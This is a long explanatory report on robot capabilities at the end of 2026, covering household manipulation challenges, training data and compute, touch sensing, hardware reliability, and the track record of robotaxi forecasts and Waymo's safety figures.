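Indoor navigation is further along. In Rivière and Denain's demanding version of the task, a robot must take a person to a destination in a large building such as a hospital or hotel, changing floors and opening doors on the way. No robot had done all of this, but several did parts of it every day. Aethon's T3 robots travel between hospital floors at less than 3 km/h. Amazon's Proteus moves loads of up to 400 kg around single-floor warehouses. At Narita Airport in Japan, WHILL's autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors using lifts connected to the wheelchair system, although they may follow fixed routes.

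Two systems that operated a lift themselves, from Loki Robotics and a research project called Mobile-Aloha, took at least five times as long as a person. Robots that could open doors were still mostly confined to laboratories. Self-closing doors are especially hard because the robot has to hold the door open while passing through, which combines manipulation with navigation. Hospitals can avoid the problem by installing automatic doors, but most households won't.

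Robots lag furthest behind people in unfamiliar buildings. Most indoor robots work in places that someone has mapped for them, and Rivière and Denain found little evidence of how they perform elsewhere. One exception is the Elios 3, a drone that inspects mine shafts, boilers and caves without GPS. It can find its way partly because it can survive bumping into the walls. General-purpose models have not solved this problem, since none of those in the Anthropic study completed a lap of an office on a real robot.

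Moving among people is harder still. According to Scientific American, Agility Robotics has spent much of the past two years getting Digit, its humanoid robot, to operate safely in a warehouse. Battery life is another limit. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, while wheeled robots that can't manage rough ground run for 10 to 20. In 2014, SteveG listed indoor navigation among the skills to be solved, and a robot that could cross a hospital might have counted as solving it. Entering any house and finding the kitchen would be a much greater achievement, and nobody has shown that robots can do it reliably.

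### Room for error

Robots navigate better than they handle objects largely because small mistakes in navigation do little harm. A robot 60 cm wide in the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide has 70 cm to spare on each side. If it drifts by 10 cm, it hits nothing and leaves the corridor unchanged, so it can measure its position again and steer back.

A key may have less than a millimetre to spare in a lock. If the robot misses, the key hits the metal and can twist in the robot's fingers, so the robot then has to work out how it is holding the key as well as correct its aim. Other mistakes can't be undone, such as dropping a glass or tearing a bin bag. Cooking adds time pressure, because an egg keeps frying while the robot recovers from an error. Rivière and Denain give two more reasons why manipulation lags behind navigation. A robot crossing a room has no contact forces to manage except those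 under its wheels or feet, and skills learned in simulation carry over to reality more reliably for navigation than for manipulation.

A robot on wheels can also stop when its software can't determine what to do, which is usually safe. But delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of a road, and a robotaxi at speed has far less room for error than a hospital cart. Humanoids lose part of this advantage because a robot on two legs falls over if its power fails. The roboticist Benjie Holson prefers what he calls centaurs, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base.

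### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

Holson's household challenges are a good test of manipulation because he chose them before anyone had trained a robot to do them. He launched them in September 2025 with the post *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which described the method that was working at the time. People teleoperated a robot through a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, then trained a neural network to imitate the recordings. Robots trained this way had cameras, simple hands and limited precision, but no sense of touch.

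Holson tried to pick tasks that would force developers beyond these limits. He set five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet or slippery jobs), each with a bronze, silver and gold task, and demonstrated the tasks himself. He expected robots to complete some of the bronze tasks within a month or two and thought the hardest tasks might take a year and a half.

Physical Intelligence had completed most of them by December. The company describes ten successes, including going through a self-closing door, unlocking a lock with a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Its robot also peeled an orange with a tool, but the company did not count this because the rules required bare fingers. Other reports give the total as 11, probably because they include the orange. The robot could not attempt the gold laundry task, hanging up an inside-out dress shirt, because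 its gripper was too wide to fit in the sleeve.

Holson had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but the robot had none. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he explains that a wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread sinking under the knife, which roughly indicates the force. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

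The robot was still far from matching a person. Its 52% average success rate might have been higher if Physical Intelligence had tried to make it as reliable as possible. Rivière and Denain estimate that it took about five times as long as a person to use the key. Folding an inside-out T-shirt, another of the challenges, takes a robot about twenty times as long. Holson warned that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take ten times as much data. Even so, he cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

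The four remaining prizes from the first set were for hanging the dress shirt, peeling the orange without a tool, pushing through a self-closing door, and using a key without a second hand to adjust it. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled the orange with its fingers in April 2026, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool. It also used the key and turned a sock inside out faster.

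Holson had by then set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. Several require quick reactions or fast movement, which the first set did not. A robot must catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, drive a nail flush with a standard hammer, and throw a yo-yo. Others require finer finger control or more patience, such as opening a granola bar, sorting five playing cards while holding them, and separating an egg yolk using the shell. The gold medal in the bedroom event is for putting on a duvet cover. Robots are allowed ten times as long as a person takes, or 46 minutes for this task.

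No team appears to have claimed a medal from the second set by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the tasks are beyond today's robots, since companies may not have tried them. But some related results suggest that they are difficult. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids at a competition in Beijing in August struggled to hammer nails. Making a bed looks more achievable, because an earlier Physical Intelligence model had done it in a basic way, but Holson's version requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

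### New objects and new tasks

Rivière and Denain concluded that transferring skills to new situations was the main bottleneck between demonstrations and useful products, because most robots had shown their skills only on the tasks and in the places they had trained for. Laundry and tidying were exceptions. A Physical Intelligence model could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied homes it had never seen almost as well as a model trained in them.

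Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report that the company's next major model worked in unfamiliar kitchens and folded laundry with a type of robot it had no laundry data for. According to The Decoder, it folded laundry as well as experienced human operators did when they first tried the task with the same robot. The comparison is unusually fair because the people also had to use a robot's grippers instead of their own hands.

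π0.7 was less capable with new kitchen appliances. Physical Intelligence had not collected demonstrations of the appliance tasks it tested, so a person coached the robot with step-by-step instructions, like those one might give to someone using the machine for the first time. Physical Intelligence calls the results "early signs" that the model can combine old skills to do new tasks. With coaching, it could put a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it failed without coaching. The team also found two related episodes in its training data. As training sets grow, it becomes harder to establish that a robot has never met anything like the task before.

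Other developers have focused on reducing the data each new task requires. Generalist AI released GEN-1 in April. It needed about an hour of robot data to learn a new task and reached 99% success on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for its predecessor, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). GEN-1.5, released in August, can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The model uses the demonstration like an example in a chatbot prompt, without further training.

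This method had an average success rate of 59% over ten tasks, according to The Rundown AI. After brief training on five minutes of data per task, the rate rose to 83%, according to the website gmagazine. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the tasks as simple and short.

Skild AI, another robotics company, has applied the idea to longer jobs. NVIDIA reports that Skild's S1 model can watch one video of an unfamiliar task and then carry out the task for up to ten minutes. It has potted a plant, made pancakes, brewed coffee and assembled kits of parts. In one test, the robot started potting a plant 11 minutes after the video was recorded. S1 completed about 66% of the steps in new multi-step tasks, compared with 9% for a similar system.

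A success rate of 66% per step is still low for a long job. If the robot couldn't recover from mistakes, it would finish a five-step task about one time in eight (0.66⁵ ≈ 0.13). S1 can recover from some errors, so it should do better, but many of its tasks have dozens of steps. Teaching it takes little effort, but this depends on the 100,000 hours of data Skild trained the model on beforehand.

In an earlier academic project, described in TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day*, a robot had already learned a thousand tasks, such as placing and folding objects, from one demonstration each. S1's results are more striking because its tasks are longer. They also suggest that Rivière and Denain's grade for cooking, one of the lowest in their survey, is out of date. Their definition of cooking included learning a new recipe from a few demonstrations, which no robot had done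 by February. Six months later, S1 was making pancakes after one demonstration. To complete the task as they defined it, a robot would still have to chop, peel, and make a pasta dish and a salad.

### Robots in homes

Some companies are now testing whether these skills work in ordinary homes. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that GigaAI, a Chinese company, had begun testing the first 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots in households by June 2026. In a model apartment, where the company could choose what was in the cupboards, the robot fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It has a humanlike upper body on wheels.

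Customers can also pay for robots by the hour. In September, Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) covered a service priced at €26 an hour. In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) described a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids to cope with cluttered homes. These services show that some companies think robots are ready to leave the laboratory, but not how much of the work the robots do by themselves. Loki Robotics, for example, ran its cleaning robots on eight-hour shifts in offices and campuses for more than six months, but people had to take control remotely in many unusual situations.

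Average success rates can also mislead, because they depend on which tasks are chosen and how much the robot practised them. Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). Physical Intelligence's model had a much lower failure rate of 48% on Holson's challenges, but the company had trained it separately for each one. A household robot would more often face tasks it hadn't been trained for.

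HumanoidMegaHub cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, up 45%, with theme parks, shops and public venues driving most of the growth. Robots can be useful there for greeting visitors or drawing a crowd, even if they can't do household tasks such as washing a pan. In warehouses, where the job is handling objects, Amazon was running a new robot model with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots by early December.

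### Sprints, backflips and edited videos

At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The previous year's winner had taken more than 20 seconds, according to SBS. This is remarkable progress in motors and balance, but it is little help in judging whether a robot could be useful in a kitchen. The track was flat and known in advance, and the runners did not have to pick anything up or stop safely. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that several runners, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish line.

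A backflip has similar advantages. It is difficult, but the movement is the same every time, so a robot can practice it thousands of times in simulation before trying it for real. A robot loading a dishwasher meets a different arrangement of plates each evening and has to notice when one slips. A cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifts can stop a robot that could easily win a race. Roberts therefore learned more from the less glamorous half of the Games, which included sorting books, laying bricks and picking up beans with tweezers.

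SBS reports that just over 40% of the events required robots to operate fully autonomously. The rules for the others allowed some human control, so a good performance in those events might partly reflect the operator's skill. The same doubt applies to company videos that do not state whether the robot was working autonomously.

Editing makes videos even harder to interpret. A company can film a task twenty times and publish the one success, and a cut can hide a person putting a dropped object back. Speeding up the film tenfold hides how long the robot pauses. Holson requires anyone claiming a medal to provide a video without cuts. He also wanted videos at normal speed, but gave up because he found it impossible to get robot companies to provide them. Some viewers complained that robots in the first challenges waved a sponge about without cleaning much, so the second set includes wiping up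 a large ketchup spill until no residue remains.

Independent tests can avoid some of these problems, but they are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that a language model can answer thousands of questions automatically, while a real robot needs hardware and someone to put everything back after each attempt. Developers can also manipulate the rankings. On RoboArena, a benchmark where volunteers compare pairs of robot models, some teams signed up as evaluators but often failed to complete their assigned comparisons.

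Long, uninterrupted runs in which someone counts the failures are more informative than short clips. Figure AI's hour-long, uncut video of package sorting showed the robot struggling and recovering. In a 24-hour run, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. In a commercial laundry, DYNA's robot then folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% of them met the required standard. These results are among the most reliable in Rivière and Denain's survey, but the items were simple and uniform. DYNA's robots had not yet handled a family's mixed laundry on the same scale.

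## Why manipulation is harder to train than language

A neural network can learn to write letters or fold towels from examples. People had written billions of pages before anyone built a language model, but hardly anyone had recorded what hands do. Many roboticists consider this shortage of recordings the main reason that robots lag. Others blame too little computing power, the lack of a sense of touch, or hardware that overheats and wears out. Each explanation implies a different pace of progress. Companies can end the shortage fairly quickly by paying people to make more recordings, but a mechanical hand that survives years of factory work could take a decade to design and test.

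### Turning a sock inside out

The largest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens, as Potter notes in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). Most of the early text came from the web. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder explains that web text stayed useful for so long because, once developers removed duplicates, almost every new page still contained something unfamiliar, even if it was only a new kind of typo. Text was so plentiful that developers could discard most of it. Cleaning one large web crawl reduced it from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes.

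Robot developers have usually had to make their own data through teleoperation. In one common arrangement, an operator moves one robot arm by hand, and a second, identical arm copies the movement. The operator might turn a sock inside out this way, for example, while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands many times a second. Someone then puts the sock back as it was, and the operator starts again. Engineers use the recordings to train a network that predicts, from the images and joint angles at each moment, what the operator did next. When the robot works alone, it carries out the network's predictions.

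Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach its robot the sock task, according to Understanding AI. The examples averaged nearly three minutes each, and the model had already trained on many other robot tasks. For another of Holson's challenges, the team peeled a large number of oranges.

Imitation also lets small errors grow. The network's predictions are never perfect, so the robot's hand drifts slightly from where the operator's would have been. The sock then looks a little different from any of the examples, so the next prediction is worse and the hand drifts further. Developers can record operators recovering from mistakes, but this takes more time.

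Recording examples is slow because a robot can produce at most 24 hours of recordings a day and needs a person throughout. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports how a robot's success at stacking crates rose with the number of examples. After 10 teleoperated examples, the robot failed all 20 attempts. It succeeded 4 times after 60 examples, 12 times after 210 and 15 times after 410, which took about 31 hours to record. The researchers then replaced all but 10 of the 410 examples with recordings from a wearable device. Recording this set took about 13 hours, with the robot needed for less than one, and the robot succeeded 13 times.

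### Recording people instead of robots

If people can record useful data without a robot, the data shortage becomes much easier to solve. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model on 20,854 hours of video, mostly from cameras that people wore on their heads in homes, shops and factories. Video contains no robot commands, so software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The model learned to predict these movements. The team then gave it up to 100 teleoperated examples of each of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck or moving liquid with a syringe. Models trained on 1,000 hours of video scored 0.30 out of 1 for progress through the tasks. The score rose to 0.71 with 20,000 hours and showed no sign of levelling off.

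The video reduced the need for robot data but did not eliminate it. One version of the model learned to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. But it had already trained on a matched set of recordings, with 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in front of similar cameras. Models trained without the video or without the matched set failed.

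Generalist AI has recorded far more. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of recordings, with 10,000 more added each week, and has a section titled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Five months later, *GEN-1* put the total at over half a million hours, as much time as 31 four-year-olds have spent awake. People made the recordings with cheap wearable devices, and the model used no robot data until it learned a specific task. On the tasks where GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate, a model that had not been trained on the recordings averaged 19%. The company chose the tasks, but some runs were long, including one in which a robot packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row.

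Demand for physical data is still growing. In 郑's *机器人开始“补脑”，卡在数据和算力上* (2026), a securities analyst relays a data company founder's estimate that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic want about a million hours now and more than 10 million next year. An unnamed expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) says an hour costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, 10 million hours would cost 6 to 8 billion yuan, or roughly $1 billion. Both estimates are second-hand, but the industry could probably afford the data even if they are several times too low. Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoids alone in 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (2026).

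Varied data may be harder to obtain. According to Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026), many VLAs still train on too few kinds of situation. In Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai, a co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, says a robot that travels 100 km along a quiet road may learn almost nothing, while a single plastic bag at a busy market junction can reveal that its laser sensor and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. Peng also thinks nobody can verify how many hours of data robots need, because many estimates are converted from the amount of text that language models use. *Teach and Grow* (2026) cites large experiments in which new objects and places often helped more than further examples of the same situation.

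### Why simulators struggle with contact

A simulator could supply unlimited variety without anyone having to reset the objects between attempts. It can also provide data on forces that video doesn't show. Huxiu adds that simulation may be the only source of training data that developers can scale up for some situations, such as work inside a nuclear plant.

Simulating the robot's own arm is fairly easy because its parts are rigid and engineers know their sizes and weights. A falling cup is also easy to simulate until it lands. Once two hard surfaces touch, pushing them together by a tiny fraction of a millimetre greatly increases the force between them, so a small error in position causes a large error in force. The simulator also has to work out every point of contact, and each one affects the others. A crumpled sock touches the fingers and itself in hundreds of places, and its shape changes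 as it moves.

Friction adds a threshold, because a surface can resist a sideways force only up to a limit. In the standard approximation, that limit is μN, where N is the force pressing the surfaces together and μ is a number that depends on the materials. If a gripper holds a 400-gram cup between two fingers, each pressing with 5 newtons, the fingers can support 2 × μ × 5 newtons, and the cup weighs about 3.9. They can support 4.0 newtons if μ is 0.40, which is enough to hold the cup, but only 3.8 if μ is 0.38, and the cup slips. A 5% error in μ therefore changes whether the simulated robot drops the cup. Nobody has measured μ for every cup in a real kitchen, and it changes with moisture, grease and wear.

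Developers partly get around this by varying the friction at random during training, so the robot learns movements that work across a wide range, such as gripping harder than necessary. This works well for walking and backflips, where the robot mostly touches a firm floor, but less well for handling a paper cup, which a harder grip would crush. Vedder favours copying real scenes into a simulator, letting the robot practise there by trial and error, then returning it to the real world. Vedder expects robotics to develop as language models did, with imitation first and trial and error afterwards.

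### One per cent of the compute

Robot models also use far less computing power in training than language models do. From trends in the leading models, Epoch AI estimated that by August 2025, the largest manipulation models used about 1% as much as frontier models in other fields. That figure overstates the computing power used for robot training itself, because it includes the training of any language or vision model built into the robot model. The largest amount Epoch AI found for robot training alone was about 10²³ operations, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as much.

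Epoch AI thinks robots would be unlikely to catch up under current conditions even if developers spent a hundred times more on chips. Companies such as Google and Nvidia build both robot models and much larger models, so they could have used more computing power for robotics if it had helped enough. They probably had too little data to make good use of it. Epoch AI bases this explanation on public commentary and correspondence with roboticists, and has not tested it experimentally. If the explanation is right, robots could improve quickly once the data exists, because these companies already have the chips.

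The 1% figure is also more than a year old. It leaves out Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training compute Epoch AI could not estimate, and the computing power that developers use to run simulators. Since then, frontier models have started to control robots. Epoch AI counts all the training behind any network that affects a robot's actions, so by that rule the gap in training compute closed when GPT-6 Astra began steering robot arms. Astra's results support the view that general computing power is not enough, because it was far better at positioning a gripper than at tasks that depend on contact, such as fitting a puzzle piece.

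Robot-specific training may be catching up too. One analyst quoted by 郑 says developers outside China now use clusters of about 100,000 chips for robot models.

### How performance grows with data

The first broad attempt to measure how much more data helps came in 2024. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power. They fitted the results for data to a power law:

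error rate = (A / D)ᵅ + E

Here D is the number of demonstrations, A and α are constants, and E is the error that more data cannot reduce. The median value of α was 0.217. If E is zero, halving the error rate takes 2^(1/0.217), or about 24 times as much data. The average α for tasks the robots had trained on implies about 6 times as much data, and the average for unfamiliar tasks implies almost 90 times as much. These averages are rough because many of the experiments had only two or three data points.

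Across the experiments, the median best success rate was 70%. At the median rate of improvement, reducing the failure rate from 30% to 1% would take about six million times as much data.

Progress since then has been much faster than this implies. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the failure rate on Generalist AI's test tasks fell from 36% to 1%, while training data roughly doubled. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes, such as more computing power, better training methods and letting the robots learn from their own attempts. Sartor and Thompson's exponent describes how well the methods of their time used data, and better methods can change it.

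Model size also matters more once data is plentiful. Generalist AI found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more recordings, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. This fits Epoch AI's view that a shortage of data had been hiding the value of computing power.

Precise work may follow a harsher rule. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested robot models on inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball, and varied how accurate they had to be. The amount of data they needed, N, closely fitted:

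log N = a + b / (P − c)

P is the error the task allows, a and b are constants, and c is a limit that depends on the system. Suppose c is 1 mm, and tightening the allowed error from 5 mm to 3 mm takes ten times as much data. Tightening it from 3 mm to 2 mm would then take a hundred times as much, and no amount of data would achieve 1 mm. To reach 1 mm, developers would have to change the system itself, for example by giving it better sensors.

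### Brooks on touch

Skin is the sensor that robots most obviously lack. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are spending billions to train humanoids on the wrong data. Videos of people's hands don't record what the hands sense. The palm and fingers of a human hand contain about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some nerve endings detect the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, while others in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

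Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

Brooks also argues that neural networks learned to recognise speech and images from recordings that people already knew how to make. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound listeners need to understand speech, and speech recognition systems start with similar processing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back to someone else, so developers do not yet know which signals a robot should learn from. Brooks expects that nobody will profitably deploy humanoids with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years.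 He has a stake in this, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids.

The argument has held up only in part. Brooks cited Holson's challenges as examples of the dexterity robots lacked, but within months Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key and spread peanut butter without any touch sensors. The woman with numb fingertips also managed to light her match. Touch often seems to make a task quicker and more reliable, but it is essential for fewer tasks than Brooks suggests. It matters most where cameras can't see, such as when someone feels for their keys in a bag.

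Touch data is also scarcer than video. One of the larger collections contains 3,000 hours, according to Huxiu, which is less than 1% of what Generalist AI has recorded by other means. The experts Huxiu interviewed blamed the sensors more than the models.

### Working with crude hands

People can do a great deal with hands much less capable than usual. Some have permanently numb fingers and guide their hands by eye. Others who have lost an arm can farm, weld and do construction work using a hook with two rigid fingers opened by a cable, with almost no sense of touch. Most robot grippers are no cruder than this hook, so their mechanical design can't be the only reason robots fail at such work. Better software should get much more out of existing grippers.

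One of Brooks's readers made a similar point about Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is still very different from most people's and is not enough for nursing or manual factory work. He added that many people without arms live great lives but could not do factory jobs unless someone reorganised the work.

Factory owners can change a task so that it requires less dexterity. Engineers can mount a screwdriver on a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip it, and detect a crossed thread by measuring the twisting force. A robot can squeeze out a line of sealant instead of pressing a floppy rubber seal into place. Some jobs are harder to change this way. People still assemble most car wiring by hand, because cables have no fixed shape and each model needs a different arrangement.

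Much of this disagreement is about what robots are for. Brooks is criticising the claim that humanoids will take over existing jobs without changes to the workplace. Redesigned factories don't support that claim, but they do show that robots could manufacture a great deal without matching the human hand. Homes and repair work are much harder to redesign, so dexterity will matter more there.

### Heat, wear and falls

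Better software cannot compensate for every weakness in the hardware. Some robot hands have 27 degrees of freedom, slightly more than a human hand, and some fingertips contain thousands of touch sensors. But Newman reports that no company has made such tiny sensors durable enough for heavy use. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for industry. Most robots still use two fingers that open and close in parallel, a design from the 1960s.

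Humanoids also overheat. Researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University found in 2025 that their robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched. The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, used to need at least half an hour of rest after carrying a light box for five minutes. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes before resting for 10, so it is idle at least 40% of the time. According to Understanding AI, it is unclear whether more expensive humanoids have the same problem, since Unitree uses cheaper parts to keep its prices low.

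Other faults appear only after long use. Some of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally once someone stood them up again. Engineers eventually discovered that a circuit board in the leg had gradually bent until crouching disconnected a cable. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in.

A falling robot can hurt people nearby, and the danger grows quickly with its size. Doubling a robot's dimensions increases its mass eightfold, and Brooks estimates that its motors then need at least eight times as much energy to keep it balanced. In a fall, that energy can swing a metal leg into a bystander. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Agility keeps its humanoids in enclosures, while 1X makes its humanoids light and flexible but still excludes families with young children from its home trials.

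### A hundred steps at 99%

Even with sound hardware, a robot must be very reliable at each step to finish a long job. If it completes each step 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To finish 99% of the time, it would have to complete each step 99.99% of the time, failing a hundredth as often.

The alternative is to notice mistakes and try again. Suppose the robot gets one more attempt at any step where it notices the failure and nothing has broken. Let p be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, d the chance that the robot can detect and undo a failure, and r the chance that the second attempt succeeds. The chance of completing a step is then:

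p + (1 − p) × d × r

| Failures the robot can detect and undo | Success of the second attempt | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% |
| Half | 99% | 60% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |
| All | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 50% | 58% |

The robot's hands are equally skilled in every row. Detecting and undoing nine failures in ten raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 90%. As the last row shows, retrying helps much less if the second attempt is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. This happens when a robot has misjudged where a slot is and keeps pushing in the wrong place. Retrying also can't help when the failure can't be undone, such as when the robot drops a glass and it breaks.

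Some robots already recover well. When someone knocked a washer out of position in GEN-1's grip, the robot sometimes put it down and picked it up again, and sometimes used its other hand, although its training had not covered these situations. Generalist AI warns that improvisation can also lead a robot to do things its owner does not want.

Long jobs also require memory. Physical Intelligence's latest model can keep a memory of up to 15 minutes of work by writing text summaries of its observations. Theophile Gervet, the president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning, while companies like his teach robots tasks of 5 to 10 minutes. Planning may be hard to separate from execution, because people often discover something partway through a task that changes the plan.

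### What more intelligence could speed up

Noticing a mistake and choosing a different approach require judgement, so better general-purpose models should help with them directly. More capable AI could also ease the data shortage, for example by writing better simulators. Writing simulators is mostly programming and mathematics, which AI is already very good at, so progress could be sudden.

Developers could collect data quickly if enough people recorded it. In 2025, Generalist AI reported collecting 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 10 million hours would take 19 years. If 100,000 people each wore a recording device for 20 hours a week, they would collect the same amount in five weeks. Touch data will take longer because developers first need sensors that last.

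AI could help design these sensors, along with stronger fingers and cooler motors, but someone still has to manufacture and test them. A large fleet can make some tests quick. To be 95% confident that a robot falls less than once in 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without a fall, which a thousand robots could complete in 30 hours. But a test that short can miss faults that develop slowly. Agility's bending circuit board caused falls only in robots that had been in use for a while, so a thousand new ones might have passed. Engineers can wear parts out faster by running them hotter or under heavier loads, but they first have to guess which parts are likely to fail.

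## What self-driving cars show about progress in robotics

Self-driving cars have already gone through the slow testing and repair that other robots now face, and people in the industry predicted when they would be ready. In 2015, Chris Urmson led the Google project that later became the company Waymo. According to Understanding AI, he told an audience that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". The next year, Ford announced a car without a steering wheel, and John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, forecast the end of car ownership.

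Rodney Brooks thought such forecasts were far too early and published his own on 1 January 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) scores his own predictions for the eighth time.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Urmson: his son will not get a driving licence at 16 | 2015 | Waymo first opened driverless rides to the public in late 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
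| Ford: mass production of a car without a steering wheel by 2021 | 2016 | Did not happen |
| Zimmer: driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2016 | Did not happen |
| Zimmer: by 2025, owning a car will "go the way of the DVD" | 2016 | Did not happen |
| Brooks: driverless taxis in 10 major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | 2018 | Waymo reached 10 markets in early 2026 |
| Brooks: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | 2018 | 14 or 15 cities by September 2026 |
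| Brooks: driverless taxis that stop anywhere in a limited part of a major city, no earlier than 2032 | 2018 | Waymo offered nearly this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Executives have cars to sell and money to raise, so the list is better evidence of how reliable company forecasts are than of how predictable the technology was.

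Brooks did much better, but the form of his forecasts helped him. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year fails only if it happens early, so slow progress can't prove it wrong. One such event arguably did come early, in San Francisco, about eight years ahead of his date. Brooks gives himself partial credit because people still help Waymo's cars remotely. His one self-driving forecast with a deadline was that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. In July 2026, he conceded in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that this forecast was in "grave danger".

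### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the US. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its total at 14 cities after it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Las Vegas followed two weeks later. Other counts are one lower, depending on how they treat neighbouring cities. Its fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, when Waymo recalled all of them to fix their software. More than 2,600 were in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Bloomberg estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

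Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* and Oh. The company's target for the end of 2026 was a million a week. It gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, but Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

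The cars also have a strong safety record. By June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its cars had 0.01 crashes involving death or serious injury per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. Crashes that caused any injury were 82% less frequent.

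Waymo publishes this comparison itself, but uses crash reports that federal regulators require, and the methods have passed peer review. The figures for human drivers include those who are drunk or tired and exclude freeway driving. None of the five cities in the comparison gets much snow.

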